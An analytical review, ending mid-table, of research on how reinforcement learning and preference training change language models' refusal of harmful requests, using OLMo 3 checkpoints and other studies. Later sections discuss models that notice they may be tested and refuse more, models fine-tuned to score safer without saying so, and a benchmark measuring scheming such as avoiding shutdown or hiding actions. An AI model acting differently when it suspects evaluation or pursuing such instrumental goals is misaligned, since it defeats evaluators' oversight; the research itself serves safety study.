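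| s1.1-32B | 95.5 → 93.8 | 81.6 → 91.6 | +34.3 |

In the run where harmful compliance fell most, the GSM8K score barely rose and the MATH500 score fell 5.8 points. This run is therefore weak evidence that RLVR improves reasoning while keeping a model safe.

It is also somewhat unclear which model that run started from. Cho and colleagues give Qwen2.5-Math-7B in their list of models, but their table of math scores places the run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model. Starting from the chat model would reverse the result. Harmful compliance on BeaverTails would have risen from 14.3% to 38.0%, and the average change over the six RLVR models would be +4.3 points instead of −3.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is much more likely to be right. The run's GSM8K score of 66.2% is close to that model's 65.6% and far below the chat model's 91.4%, and the text describes the comparison of algorithms as one on the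 math model. Confirming this would require the training configuration.

### The rise in the 32B chat model

The largest model shows the clearest sign of erosion. On BeaverTails, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful help on 99 of 1,000 prompts before RLVR and 157 after it. This rise of 5.8 percentage points is about 3.9 standard errors, even in an unpaired comparison. The score from the second judge, DeBERTa, also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35.

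| Model after RLVR | BeaverTails, before → after (of 1,000) | Other four sets, before → after (of 418) |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, GRPO on math | 99 → 157 | 40 → 39 |
| 7B, GRPO on math | 143 → 171 | 63 → 68 |
| CodeR1 | 143 → 149 | 63 → 66 |

The 32B model's harmful compliance did not change on the other four sets. If it had risen by the same proportion as on BeaverTails, we would expect about 63 harmful replies instead of 39, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Perhaps the training weakened refusal only for some kinds of request, and BeaverTails has more of those. Testing only the four smaller sets would have shown no effect in this model.

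The 7B chat model's rise on BeaverTails was smaller, from 14.3% to 17.1%. In an unpaired test, this is about 1.7 standard errors, which falls short of the usual threshold for significance, but a paired test would reach it if fewer than about 20% of the labels changed. Cho and colleagues have the individual labels but reported paired tests only for the pooled data.

Both rises come from single training runs, and the models improved remarkably little at mathematics in those runs. The 7B model lost one point on each of GSM8K and MATH500, while the 32B model gained 0.1 and 0.6 points. Scores on the 2024 AIME rose by 6.7 points for the 7B model and 3.4 for the 32B model, but the exam has only 30 problems, so the 7B model answered two more correctly and the 32B model one more.

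### How fair the comparison with supervised training is

Most of the RLVR models have 7 billion parameters and both supervised models have 32 billion, so the pooled contrast mixes the effect of training method with that of model size. The contrast mostly holds when the models start from the same 32B chat model. In that comparison, RLVR raised harmful compliance by 4.0 points, OpenThinker's supervised training by 15.2 and s1.1's by 34.3. The increases from supervised training were several times larger, and noise or the choice of judge seem unlikely to explain the difference.

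The implications for a developer who wants better reasoning are less clear, because the supervised models gained 10 to 12 points on MATH500 and at least 40 on the AIME, while the 32B RLVR model gained almost nothing. A fair comparison would train a 32B model with RLVR until it matched those gains, then measure its harmful compliance. If compliance stayed near 14%, that would be good evidence that the training method matters. If it kept rising along with the math scores, much of the difference would be due to how far each model had been trained.

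Cho and colleagues conclude that the verifiability of the reward protects safety, but their data don't isolate its effect. The supervised models also learned from a stronger model's long reasoning, which the RLVR models never saw. Differences between supervised recipes are evidently large too, since s1.1 and OpenThinker differ by 19 points even though neither had a verifiable reward.

### GRPO against REINFORCE++

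Cho and colleagues compare GRPO and REINFORCE++ on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and report only a slight difference in safety, based on DeBERTa scores. The change in this score between two models can range from −4 to +4. On BeaverTails, the model scored 2.86 after GRPO and 2.76 after REINFORCE++, a gap of about 0.1. Few people would call the difference slight on the yes/no judge, which gives 52.6% after GRPO and 38.0% after REINFORCE++, a gap of 14.6 points, or 6.6 standard errors.

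Neither figure is much evidence about the algorithms, though, because different teams trained the models. Zeng and colleagues trained the GRPO model on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, using Qwen's chat format. The REINFORCE++ model came from the AWS runs, which used other training data and the same minimal format as the safety test. The models also ended up with very different abilities, scoring 90.2% and 66.2% respectively on GSM8K. Cho and colleagues write that they varied only one feature at a time in these comparisons, but that can't be true of this one.

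The comparison also could not have shown which algorithm preserves refusal better, even if everything else had matched, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B refused so few harmful requests before training. Testing that would require running the same experiment on a chat model, ideally with several seeds.

Zeng and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison of PPO and GRPO, but they measured accuracy and response length, not safety. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each algorithm on the same problems with the same settings, and the two runs converged to similar accuracy, with GRPO slightly ahead. Running harmful prompts through the two models would compare the algorithms at nearly equal math ability, but it would still reveal little about refusal.

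### Seven billion parameters against 32 billion

The size comparison is better grounded, because Cho and colleagues trained both models themselves and started both from chat models. They again describe the difference as slight. On BeaverTails, the harmful-compliance rate rose by 2.8 points in the 7B model and 5.8 in the 32B model. The gap of 3.0 points has a standard error of about 2.2, which makes it too uncertain to establish whether size affects the rate of erosion. The Tülu 3 runs showed the reverse order, with larger models losing less, but both patterns rest on single runs.

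The two models also had different KL penalties, with β apparently ten times larger for the 32B model. Cho and colleagues' table of values is a little ambiguous, but this reading is almost certainly right because the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe uses the same two values, with the larger one for models above 14 billion parameters. The larger penalty should have kept the 32B model closer to its starting point. If that helps preserve refusal at all, the gap between the two sizes would have been wider with equal penalties. This is speculative, since both penalties are tiny compared with the reward.

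### Code against math

Cho and colleagues compare the two tasks using CodeR1 and their own 7B math model. Harmful compliance over all the prompts rose by 0.6 points for CodeR1 and 2.3 points for the math model, a difference well within the noise. CodeR1's average DeBERTa score fell by 0.21, from 1.36 to 1.15, which is the largest change in either direction among the six RLVR models, though Cho and colleagues call it negligible. CodeR1 was therefore distinctly safer than the chat model by the DeBERTa score but about the same by the compliance rate. The DeBERTa score may reflect the style of CodeR1's replies, since the DeBERTa model was trained to predict a score and not to check whether the request was fulfilled.

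The "before" measurement has a more basic problem. *Code-R1*, ganler's GitHub page for the project, reports that training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a separate release from the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Cho and colleagues used as the baseline. The measured change therefore combines the effect of code training with any difference in refusal between the two releases. If the 1M model refused more often before training, code training reduced refusal by more than the figures suggest, and if it refused less often, the training might have increased refusal. Testing the 1M model on the same 1,418 prompts would take an afternoon and remove this uncertainty.

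CodeR1 learned its task. ganler reports two versions, one trained on about 2,000 LeetCode problems for 1,088 GRPO steps and one on 12,000 problems for 832 steps. Their average scores on three coding benchmarks rose from 57.1 to 61.2 and 62.5. The developers filtered 26,000 candidate problems down to 10,000 with verified tests, because faulty tests had rewarded wrong programs and confused the model. A failure to train therefore can't explain the small change in CodeR1's harmful compliance, though it might for the 7B math model. The code and math recipes also differ in data, number of steps, prompt format and starting model, so comparing them doesn't show whether training on code weakens refusal less than training on math.

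### How much training the models received

The interpretation of the flat math scores depends on which problems Cho and colleagues used for training. They name GSM8K in the main text and the table of math scores, but the MATH training set, levels 1 to 5, in the appendix. With GSM8K, much of the training would have had no effect, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all eight sampled answers are correct. If the 7B chat model solved the training problems as often as the test problems, 91.4% of the time, then at least 49% of its groups of eight would have been all correct (0.914⁸). For the 32B model, at 95.5%, at least 69% would have been. With MATH, where the 7B model began at 77.2%, the same bound is only 13%, so the model could have learned from far more of the problems.

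Early stopping adds to the uncertainty. Cho and colleagues don't say at which step they stopped training or what they monitored to decide. Each model therefore gives a compliance measurement at only one point in training, an unknown number of steps from the start.

No later version of the study appears to resolve these questions. Cho and colleagues posted it in November 2025 for a workshop at the AAAI-26 conference. Amazon's copy has the same tables, and there seems to be no published reply.

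Collecting most of the missing curve would have taken little extra work. Zeng and colleagues tested their models every five steps, but only on math benchmarks. Running the 1,000 BeaverTails prompts at the same intervals during the 32B run would have shown whether the 58 extra harmful replies appeared in the first few steps or accumulated until training stopped.

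## OLMo 3 at each released training stage

Cho and colleagues compared models from several teams, and for some of them the starting model or the training problems are uncertain. OLMo 3 is much better documented, because Ai2 released the training data and a checkpoint for every stage. Latif and colleagues tested twelve of the 7B checkpoints on the same harmful prompts with the same judge. They found that preference training raised harmful compliance in both chat branches. Reinforcement learning then lowered it in one branch and left it roughly unchanged in the other.

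### Three branches from one base model

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the full training process in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained the 7B base model on about 6 trillion tokens. The last part included 100 billion tokens chosen to improve math, code and general knowledge, with some instruction data and written reasoning. The base model had therefore seen assistant-style text before post-training.

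Three branches grow from it:

- **Think** writes a long reasoning trace before its answer. It went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training with DPO and then reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** answers directly and went through the same three kinds of training. Its supervised stage started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint, not from the base model, because this improved its benchmark scores.
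- **RL-Zero** consists of five models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, each on different training data.

Including the base model, there are twelve checkpoints. Instruct's training starts from Think's supervised checkpoint, so the difference between the two supervised models shows the effect of a second round of supervised training rather than of two recipes applied to the same starting point.

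Both chat branches had safety examples from CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak in their supervised and preference data. The table shows totals of the counts Ettinger and colleagues list for the 7B models.

| Stage | Think: total | Think: safety | Instruct: total | Instruct: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 2,268,468 | 89,642 (4.0%) | 2,152,112 | 110,295 (5.1%) |
| Preference pairs | 200,000 | 11,881 (5.9%) | 259,922 | 26,671 (10.3%) |
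| RL prompts | 104,869 | None listed | 171,950 | None listed |

(*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* gives about 105,000 RL prompts for Instruct, which is the Think total here, so that paper probably used the wrong count.)

The two branches were also trained to refuse using replies from different models. For Think, the developers had DeepSeek-R1 write the replies to the safety prompts, including the reasoning. For Instruct, they replaced older replies by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Safety tests that Tu and colleagues cite suggest that DeepSeek-R1 refuses less reliably. If so, the Think model may have acquired some of that weakness.

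### What the reinforcement learning rewarded

Only about half of the RL prompts in either chat branch are math or code.

| Prompts | Think | Instruct | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 30,186 (29%) | 64,000 (37%) | A program compares the answer with the stored one |
| Code | 23,110 (22%) | 20,000 (12%) | A program runs tests |
| Instruction following | 30,186 (29%) | 38,000 (22%) | A program checks that the reply meets every constraint |
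| General chat | 21,387 (20%) | 49,950 (29%) | A Qwen3 32B model gives a score from 0 to 1 |

A change in refusal during this stage therefore can't be attributed to math and code rewards. Tülu 3 had the same problem because it also trained on instruction-following prompts, and OLMo 3 adds rewards from a language model that scores chat replies.

None of the listed datasets is a safety dataset, but the chat prompts could still have taught the models something about refusal. Some come from Tülu 3's supervised data, which included safety prompts, and others come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For the Tülu prompts, the developers extracted reference answers, and the scoring model compares each reply with the reference, so refusing earns the reward if the reference is a refusal. For prompts without a reference, the reward depends on whether the scoring model scores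 refusals highly. The developers removed Tülu prompts where sample answers overlapped too little or too much with the reference, which may have removed many refusals. Running a harm classifier over the released chat prompts would show how many harmful requests remain.

The RL algorithm is a modified GRPO with no KL penalty. It subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so when three of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375. It also discards groups whose answers all earned the same reward. Ettinger and colleagues keep drawing new prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards, a method they call active sampling. They relied on it for the 32B Think model. For the 7B model, they removed in advance the prompts that the DPO model solved in more than 62.5% of its attempts.

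Active sampling weakens the argument that refusal should level off when reward does, because it replaces prompts that no longer produce updates. When the developers used it in a math run, every batch stayed full of answers that carried a training signal, whereas without it the share of such answers fell. With active sampling, the weights keep changing as long as some prompts still produce mixed results, so refusal could keep changing too.

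### Unsafe rates in the two chat branches

Latif and colleagues gave each checkpoint 436 SORRY-Bench prompts (a loading error removed four of the 440) and the 1,200 public AILuminate prompts. Each model wrote one greedy reply per prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged only the final answer. The last column gives the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the benchmark's own judge marked as fulfilled.

| 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench unsafe | AILuminate unsafe | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
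|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Think, supervised | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| Instruct, supervised | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |

Supervised training had by far the largest effect. Preference training then raised all six measured rates, three in each branch. On AILuminate, the rate rose 4.1 points for Instruct and 4.4 for Think, about 4 and 3 standard errors respectively, even without pairing the prompts.

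In the Instruct branch, reinforcement learning had little effect on how often the model gave unsafe answers. The rate fell by 1.4 points on SORRY-Bench (from 23 answers to 17) and rose by 0.9 points on AILuminate. Across both benchmarks, the model gave about 130 unsafe answers out of 1,636 before this stage and about 135 after it, so the SORRY-Bench fall alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the model safer.

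The Think branch shows a clearer change. Unsafe answers fell from about 271 to about 217 across the two benchmarks, a drop of roughly 2.6 standard errors in an unpaired comparison. The drop is larger under SORRY-Bench's own judge, at 11.7 points, and reverses the entire rise from preference training. These results are fairly good evidence that the Think model's answers complied with harmful requests less often as reinforcement learning progressed, but they don't measure compliance in its traces.

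The Instruct model's AILuminate rate doubled from 4.8% at the supervised checkpoint to 9.8%, but preference training accounts for 4.1 of the 5.0 points. The starting point matters here too, because someone who compared only those two checkpoints might blame reinforcement learning for the increase.

When Latif and colleagues repeated the test of the supervised Instruct checkpoint, the unsafe rate was 0.9 points higher on SORRY-Bench and 0.6 points higher on AILuminate. Only 63% of the replies on SORRY-Bench and 55% on AILuminate were identical in both tests. From supervised Instruct to final Instruct, the unsafe rate rose 0.9 points on SORRY-Bench, which is no more than the difference between two tests of the same weights. It rose 5.0 points on AILuminate, about eight times the difference between the two tests on that benchmark.

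In paired comparisons, the final Think model was less safe than the final Instruct model by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 points on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). The gap was already there after supervised training, where Instruct had received a second round of safety examples and Think had not, so it isn't good evidence that reasoning makes a model less safe. Latif and colleagues also decline to attribute the gap to reasoning.

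### Why preference training raised compliance

The rise during preference training occurred even though safety prompts made up a larger share of the preference data than of the supervised data. The way the developers built the preference pairs may explain it.

For most prompts, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. DPO on these pairs trains OLMo 3 to respond more like the 32B model, in whatever ways the two differ. If the 32B model helps with a dubious request and the 0.6B model declines, DPO raises the probability of helping. Small Qwen3 models generally comply with harmful requests more often than larger ones, so most pairs on plainly harmful prompts probably train the model to refuse. The Instruct data also contains pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, with the worst-scoring response as the rejected one. A refusal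 could easily score worst if GPT-4.1 scored mainly for usefulness.

According to Ai2 (2026), researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that preference training improved OLMo's general abilities but also made it comply more with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions framed as a story or hypothetical scenario. They traced part of this increase to specific preference pairs, some of which came from Dolci, the OLMo 3 preference dataset. In these pairs, the preferred response encouraged the model to comply, and the rejected one discouraged it from answering.

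Goodfire's method, predictive data debugging, estimates which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or suppress before anyone runs the full training. The researchers then made targeted changes to the training and tested whether these reduced harmful compliance without losing the general gains. They also used the method to find changes that nobody had thought to test for. For example, preference training made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

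Ai2 gives no rates, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from these pairs or how well the changes worked. Still, Ai2 and the audit agree on the direction, and DPO also reduced refusal in the Tülu 3 models and in Lu and colleagues' 1B models. The OLMo case adds a plausible cause that researchers can examine in the data, since every pair records which response the training favoured. Math rewards don't record whether training favoured refusal. For the chat part of OLMo's reinforcement learning, researchers could get the closest equivalent by collecting the scoring model's grades on prompts that look harmful.

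### Ai2's own safety scores

Ettinger and colleagues report one safety score per model in their main results, with higher scores meaning safer. These scores give a second measurement of the 7B models and extend the comparison to the 32B models, which the audit didn't cover.

| Model | After supervised training | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
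| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 at step 750, 83.6 at step 2,300 |

The two sources agree that Think is less safe than Instruct, though Ai2's gap is much wider. They agree less well about what each stage did to the 7B models:

| Stage | Ai2's safety score | SORRY-Bench unsafe rate | AILuminate unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B, DPO | +0.4 | +2.3 | +4.1 |
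| Instruct 7B, RL | −2.3 | −1.4 | +0.9 |
| Think 7B, DPO | +1.9 | +3.3 | +4.4 |
| Think 7B, RL | +3.0 | −4.6 | −2.9 |

All three measures improved during Think's reinforcement learning. During preference training, both models became slightly safer by Ai2's score but complied with more harmful requests in the audit. In the Instruct branch, most of the decline in safety came during preference training according to the audit, but all of it came during reinforcement learning according to Ai2's score.

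The disagreement may come partly from what the score measures. If the score includes helpfulness on harmless requests, as Tülu 3's safety average did, a general loss of caution could leave it unchanged. The test conditions also differed. Ai2 sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a limit of 32,768 tokens and averaged three runs for the 7B models. The audit used one greedy reply, with a limit of 12,000 tokens for Think and 1,024 for Instruct. Chance may explain the 0.4-point change, since several of Ai2's other benchmarks vary by about a point from run to run, but it is less likely to explain the 4-point rises on AILuminate.

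These scores show no consistent effect of model size. During reinforcement learning, the Instruct score fell by 2.3 points at 7B and rose by 0.6 at 32B. The Think score rose by 3.0 points at 7B and by 3.5 in the first 750 steps at 32B. The 32B Think model used the data mixture that the developers had tuned on the 7B model, which makes this comparison fairer than the one in Tülu 3. But each figure comes from one training run, and the 32B Instruct model was allowed to write replies twice as long during training as the 7B Instruct model.

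### One checkpoint per stage and the question of speed

Checkpoints released after each training stage show which kind of training changed refusal, but not how quickly. The Think model's SORRY-Bench rate fell from 12.2% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. It could have dropped within the first 50 steps, fallen slowly throughout, or risen before falling.

The three training stages can't be plotted on one curve because their units differ. Supervised training is measured in examples, preference training in pairs, and reinforcement learning in sampled answers, and each unit moves the weights by a different amount. A rise of 4 points over 200,000 pairs therefore can't be converted into a rate per RL step.

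Some of the released checkpoints don't lie on a single training path. The Think supervised model is a weighted average of two models trained with different learning rates. For Instruct, the developers ran reinforcement learning from two DPO models, one with the best average score and one that gave better answers in informal testing. They then chose a final checkpoint by average score, reply length and further informal testing. If the released RL model came from the DPO candidate that they didn't release, the difference between the released DPO and RL checkpoints would include differences between the two DPO models as well as the effect of reinforcement learning. Because the developers chose the final checkpoint by these criteria, there is also no reason to think refusal had stopped changing by then.

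Some runs from OLMo 3's development would have been more useful for tracking refusal. To choose the training data, Ettinger and colleagues trained an intermediate supervised model on one dataset at a time and followed its benchmark scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps. They also used math-only training to test changes to the algorithm. A supervised OLMo model already refuses most harmful requests, so measuring refusal during the math-only runs would have shown whether math rewards alone erode it. The single-domain training curves they show track instruction following and chat quality. Training only on instruction following lowered the chat score, while mixed training maintained it. Narrow rewards can therefore damage abilities outside their domain, possibly including refusal.

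### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The RL-Zero models are the only ones in the release that were trained on math alone or code alone. The math model was trained on about 13,300 problems. The developers took the code, instruction-following and chat prompts from the Think model's RL data. All five runs started from the same base weights.

| Training data | SORRY-Bench unsafe | AILuminate unsafe | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
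|---|---|---|---|
| None (Base) | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Math | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| Instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
| Mix of all four | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |

Math training made little difference to the unsafe rate, as measured by the main judge. The rate fell by 3.9 points on SORRY-Bench and rose by 3.8 on AILuminate. Pooled over the 1,636 prompts, it rose from 36.4% to 38.1%, which is about one standard error. After code training, the SORRY-Bench rate was 13.3 points lower, a drop of about 4 standard errors, but the AILuminate rate was only 2.6 points lower, which could be chance.

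A lower unsafe rate after code training doesn't necessarily mean that the model refuses more. The base model gave no harmful help on 61% of the SORRY-Bench prompts, but many of those replies may have been rambling continuations of the prompt rather than refusals. A model rewarded only for programs might answer a request for a threatening letter with a Python function, and the judge would call that safe. Ettinger and colleagues found that Essential AI's Rnj-1 Instruct wrote code even in reply to safety prompts. The uneven result on the two benchmarks also fits this explanation better than the idea that the model learned to refuse, which should have lowered both rates.

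The test format may also account for some of the fall. Latif and colleagues gave the base model each request as raw text to continue, but gave the RL-Zero models the request in a chat template. A template can make a model behave more like an assistant, and this base model had seen instruction data during pretraining, possibly including refusals. The template alone could therefore explain part of the difference between Base and the RL-Zero models. Testing the base model with the RL-Zero template would separate the effect of the template from that of RL training. The limit of 4,096 tokens may matter too, because the RL-Zero models trained with up to 16,000 and a long reply could be cut off during its reasoning, before the harmful part.

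Instruction-following training gave the largest fall, and SORRY-Bench's own judge agrees with the main judge on this. The result is somewhat surprising, because a model trained to follow every constraint might be expected to obey harmful requests too, which is the suggested explanation for the Tülu 3 losses on jailbreaks. But the reward in this training depends only on checkable features such as length or a required keyword, so a reply with no useful content can still earn full marks. A base model trained this way might learn to write well-formed answers with poor content. The result doesn't contradict the Tülu explanation, because the base model had little refusal to lose and the audit's main comparison used plain requests, not jailbreaks.

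The five models started from identical weights and ended between 10.3% and 55.7% on SORRY-Bench, a much wider range than any change during reinforcement learning in the chat branches. When the starting model rarely refuses, the unsafe rate mostly measures how much usable help the model gives, which depends on what the training rewarded. As with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Cho and colleagues' study, a change from such a starting point doesn't show whether a chat model would keep its refusals.

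Even the large rise after chat training depends on which model judges the replies. In a separate comparison of three judges, Claude Haiku rated 67% of the chat-trained model's replies unsafe, against 50% for the base model. The other two judges rated the chat-trained model slightly safer than the base model, at 31% against 33% for a GPT model and 21% against 28% for Claude Opus. Latif and colleagues looked at 246 cases where the judges disagreed and found that Haiku alone had called the reply unsafe in 134 of them, often because it contained a borderline explanation or a long discussion of a harmful topic. Rewards for good chat replies would encourage that kind of text. SORRY-Bench's own judge also found a large rise, with 89.0% for the chat-trained model against 55.4% for the base model, so the rise may well be real, but people would have to read and label a sample of the replies to confirm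 it.

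## OLMo 3 at successive steps of reinforcement learning

Ai2 also released copies of its Think models saved partway through reinforcement learning, and two groups have used them to follow a behaviour step by step. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) measures how often the 32B model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) measures how often the 7B model describes scheming or power-seeking when given a role to play. Neither group published how often its model complied with harmful requests at each step, and no such record appears to exist for a plain math or code run of any model. Such records do exist for other kinds of training.

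### Compliance curves from other kinds of training

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards models for answering harmful requests. The researchers tested the models on harmful requests rewritten as mathematics. gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave harmful answers 82% of the time after 60 steps and 92% after 120. Models that had first been trained to follow a written description of good character gave harmful answers 51–71% of the time after 60 steps and 85–91% after 120. Testing only at step 60 would therefore have suggested that character training protects refusal fairly well, when almost none of that protection remained at step 120. These speeds are a poor guide to math training, where the reward doesn't involve harmful requests.

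*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) measured harmful responses at intermediate checkpoints of DPO, the preference training stage just before reinforcement learning, and found that susceptibility to some attacks emerged during that stage. OLMo 3 7B gave harmful answers to roleplay attacks 39.3% of the time after supervised training and 70.0% after DPO. On the plain AILuminate requests in Latif and colleagues' audit, DPO added only about 4 points. Reinforcement learning may therefore start from a model that is far weaker against roleplay than its score on plain requests suggests.

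### Ten checkpoints of the 32B model

Reasoning models sometimes write in their trace that a request looks like a safety test, which is called verbalized evaluation awareness. A model that suspects a test might refuse more often than it would with a real user. If so, and if the suspicion becomes more common during training, measured compliance would fall even if the model treated real users the same way.

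Bharadwaj and Kirk tested OLMo 3.1 32B Think at ten points in its reinforcement learning, from step 50 to step 2,300. They used 444 prompts, with 100 each from the harmful-request sets Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, and 44 from AgentHarm, which covers misuse of AI agents. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, or 3,552 per checkpoint. A language-model judge then checked each trace for a passage in which the model considers that someone may be evaluating it.

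Over the ten checkpoints, such passages became about 1.5 times as common on average and 2 to 2.5 times as common on Fortress. Fortress, which has longer and more realistic prompts, produced the fewest of these passages at every stage, while bare harmful requests produced many more. The rise was uneven, but the dips and jumps tended to occur at the same checkpoints on all five prompt sets, so they probably reflect real differences between neighbouring checkpoints rather than chance. Compliance might fluctuate in the same way, in which case comparing only two checkpoints could make a fluctuation look like a trend.

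Each point is also less precise than the number of responses suggests, because the eight responses to a prompt tend to resemble each other. Bharadwaj and Kirk estimate that the responses on one prompt set carry about as much information as 200 independent ones. At that sample size, a rise from 3% to 6% would be only about 1.5 standard errors, so the evidence for a rise comes mainly from the whole sequence of points and from seeing the rise on all five prompt sets.

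At the end of OLMo 3's pretraining, about 1.2% of the traces that followed the expected format mentioned a possible test. Supervised training raised the share sharply, DPO lowered it, and reinforcement learning raised it again. The supervised data may explain the first increase. On 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the supervised and the preference data, DeepSeek-R1's responses, which the model learned to imitate, mentioned a possible test 21% of the time.

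The fall during DPO is harder to explain. Such a passage appeared in 8% of the preferred responses, which came from Qwen3 32B, and 1.6% of the rejected ones, which came from Qwen3 0.6B. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the share fell because 8% is below 21%. But DPO trains the model on the difference between the two responses in a pair. If the responses differed only in whether they contained the passage, pairs where only the preferred response had it would outnumber the reverse by about five to one, and DPO should have made it more common. Some other difference between the responses must have outweighed this. Bharadwaj and Kirk also examined the 7B versions of the datasets, although they tested the 32B model, for which Ai2 released separate data.

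Nobody knows why reinforcement learning raised the share again, since Ai2 did not release the responses the model wrote during training. The effect may not be unique to OLMo. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work that found a large increase after reinforcement learning aimed purely at capabilities. OLMo's increase can't be attributed to math and code rewards alone, because the Think recipe also rewarded instruction following and chat.

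### How far awareness can inflate refusal

Bharadwaj and Kirk followed up a study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In that study, *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) ran open-weight models on about 19 benchmarks. The models mentioned that they might be being tested in roughly 3–6% of responses, and in those responses they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. The share of responses that mentioned a possible test nearly doubled between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1.

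The size of the resulting distortion is easy to work out. If v is the share of responses that mention a test, d is the extra refusal in those responses and r is the refusal rate in all the others, then

measured refusal = r + v × d

Suppose v rises from 3% to 6%, d is 18 points and r stays the same. Measured refusal rises by 0.03 × 18 = 0.54 points, so measured compliance falls by about half a point, although the model behaves no differently in either kind of response. The table gives this case and three others. The last is hypothetical and covers bare harmful requests, where these passages are more common.

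| Share that mentions a test | Extra refusal in those responses | Fall in measured compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 3% → 6% | 3 points | 0.09 points |
| 3% → 6% | 18 points | 0.54 points |
| 3% → 6% | 3 → 18 points | 0.99 points |
| 20% → 30% | 18 points | 1.8 points |

A half-point difference is smaller than the 0.9-point gap Latif and colleagues found when they tested the same OLMo weights twice on SORRY-Bench. Growing awareness could hide a small rise in harmful compliance, but not a rise of 5 or 10 points unless the share of responses showing awareness became very large.

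Even this calculation may overstate the effect, because the prompts that most often lead the model to mention a test may also be the ones it refuses most often. In a hypothetical example, a model gives 100 responses to each of two prompts. On the first, which is crude, it mentions a test in 50 responses and refuses 90% of the time whether or not it mentions one. On the second, which is realistic, it mentions a test in 10 responses and refuses 50% of the time either way. Across both prompts, the model refuses in 50 of the 60 responses that mention a test (83%) and in 90 of the 140 that don't (64%). This 19-point gap comes entirely from the difference between the prompts, since mentioning a test had no effect on refusal for either one.

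Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared responses to the same prompt. They took the Fortress questions for which the model mentioned a test in only some responses, and compared the refusal rates of the two groups of responses at each checkpoint. The gap seemed to widen over reinforcement learning, though it varied widely from one checkpoint to the next. There was no clear pattern during supervised training.

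That much variation is expected with samples this small. If 5% of the 800 Fortress responses at a checkpoint mentioned a test, that would be 40 responses. They would come from at most about a third of the prompts if they fell at random, and from fewer if they clustered. A refusal rate based on 40 responses has a standard error of around 8 points. A real gap of 5 points would be very hard to see at any one step, so the widening is best treated as a lead to follow up.

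Experiments that intervene on the reasoning give mixed results. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Aranguri and Bloom found that evaluation awareness causes extra refusals in one model, Kimi K2.5, on Fortress. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) worked with open-weight reasoning models, writing the opening of each model's reasoning and letting it continue, and found only a limited effect on benchmark behaviour. The effect may differ between models, and neither result is about OLMo.

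A low share of such passages doesn't rule out inflated scores, either. Schoen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that describe how safety evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer without writing anything about being tested. The formula above accounts only for suspicion that a model writes down.

Bharadwaj and Kirk mainly studied awareness, and they needed refusal labels only for Fortress to compute the gap. They put all the generated responses in a public repository, including 35,520 from the ten reinforcement learning checkpoints. Anyone with access to a harm judge could therefore plot compliance from step 50 to step 2,300 without running OLMo 3. The curve would still describe a mixed-reward run, and it would lack a point at step 0 unless the researcher also judged the responses from the DPO checkpoint.

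### Instrumental goals at sixteen checkpoints

Alparslan and colleagues tested the 7B Think model after supervised training, after DPO, at 13 points from step 50 to step 1,375 of reinforcement learning, and at the end. They studied instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown, gaining resources or hiding what they are doing. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks. In one, the model helps organize a climate conference that influential skeptics plan to attend, and the prompt asks what it would do, including steps that humans might not notice.

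Every checkpoint ran the same tasks with the same system prompt and greedy decoding. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as positive. Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored the same saved responses as a check.

| Checkpoint | Positive tasks (of 76) | Rate | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
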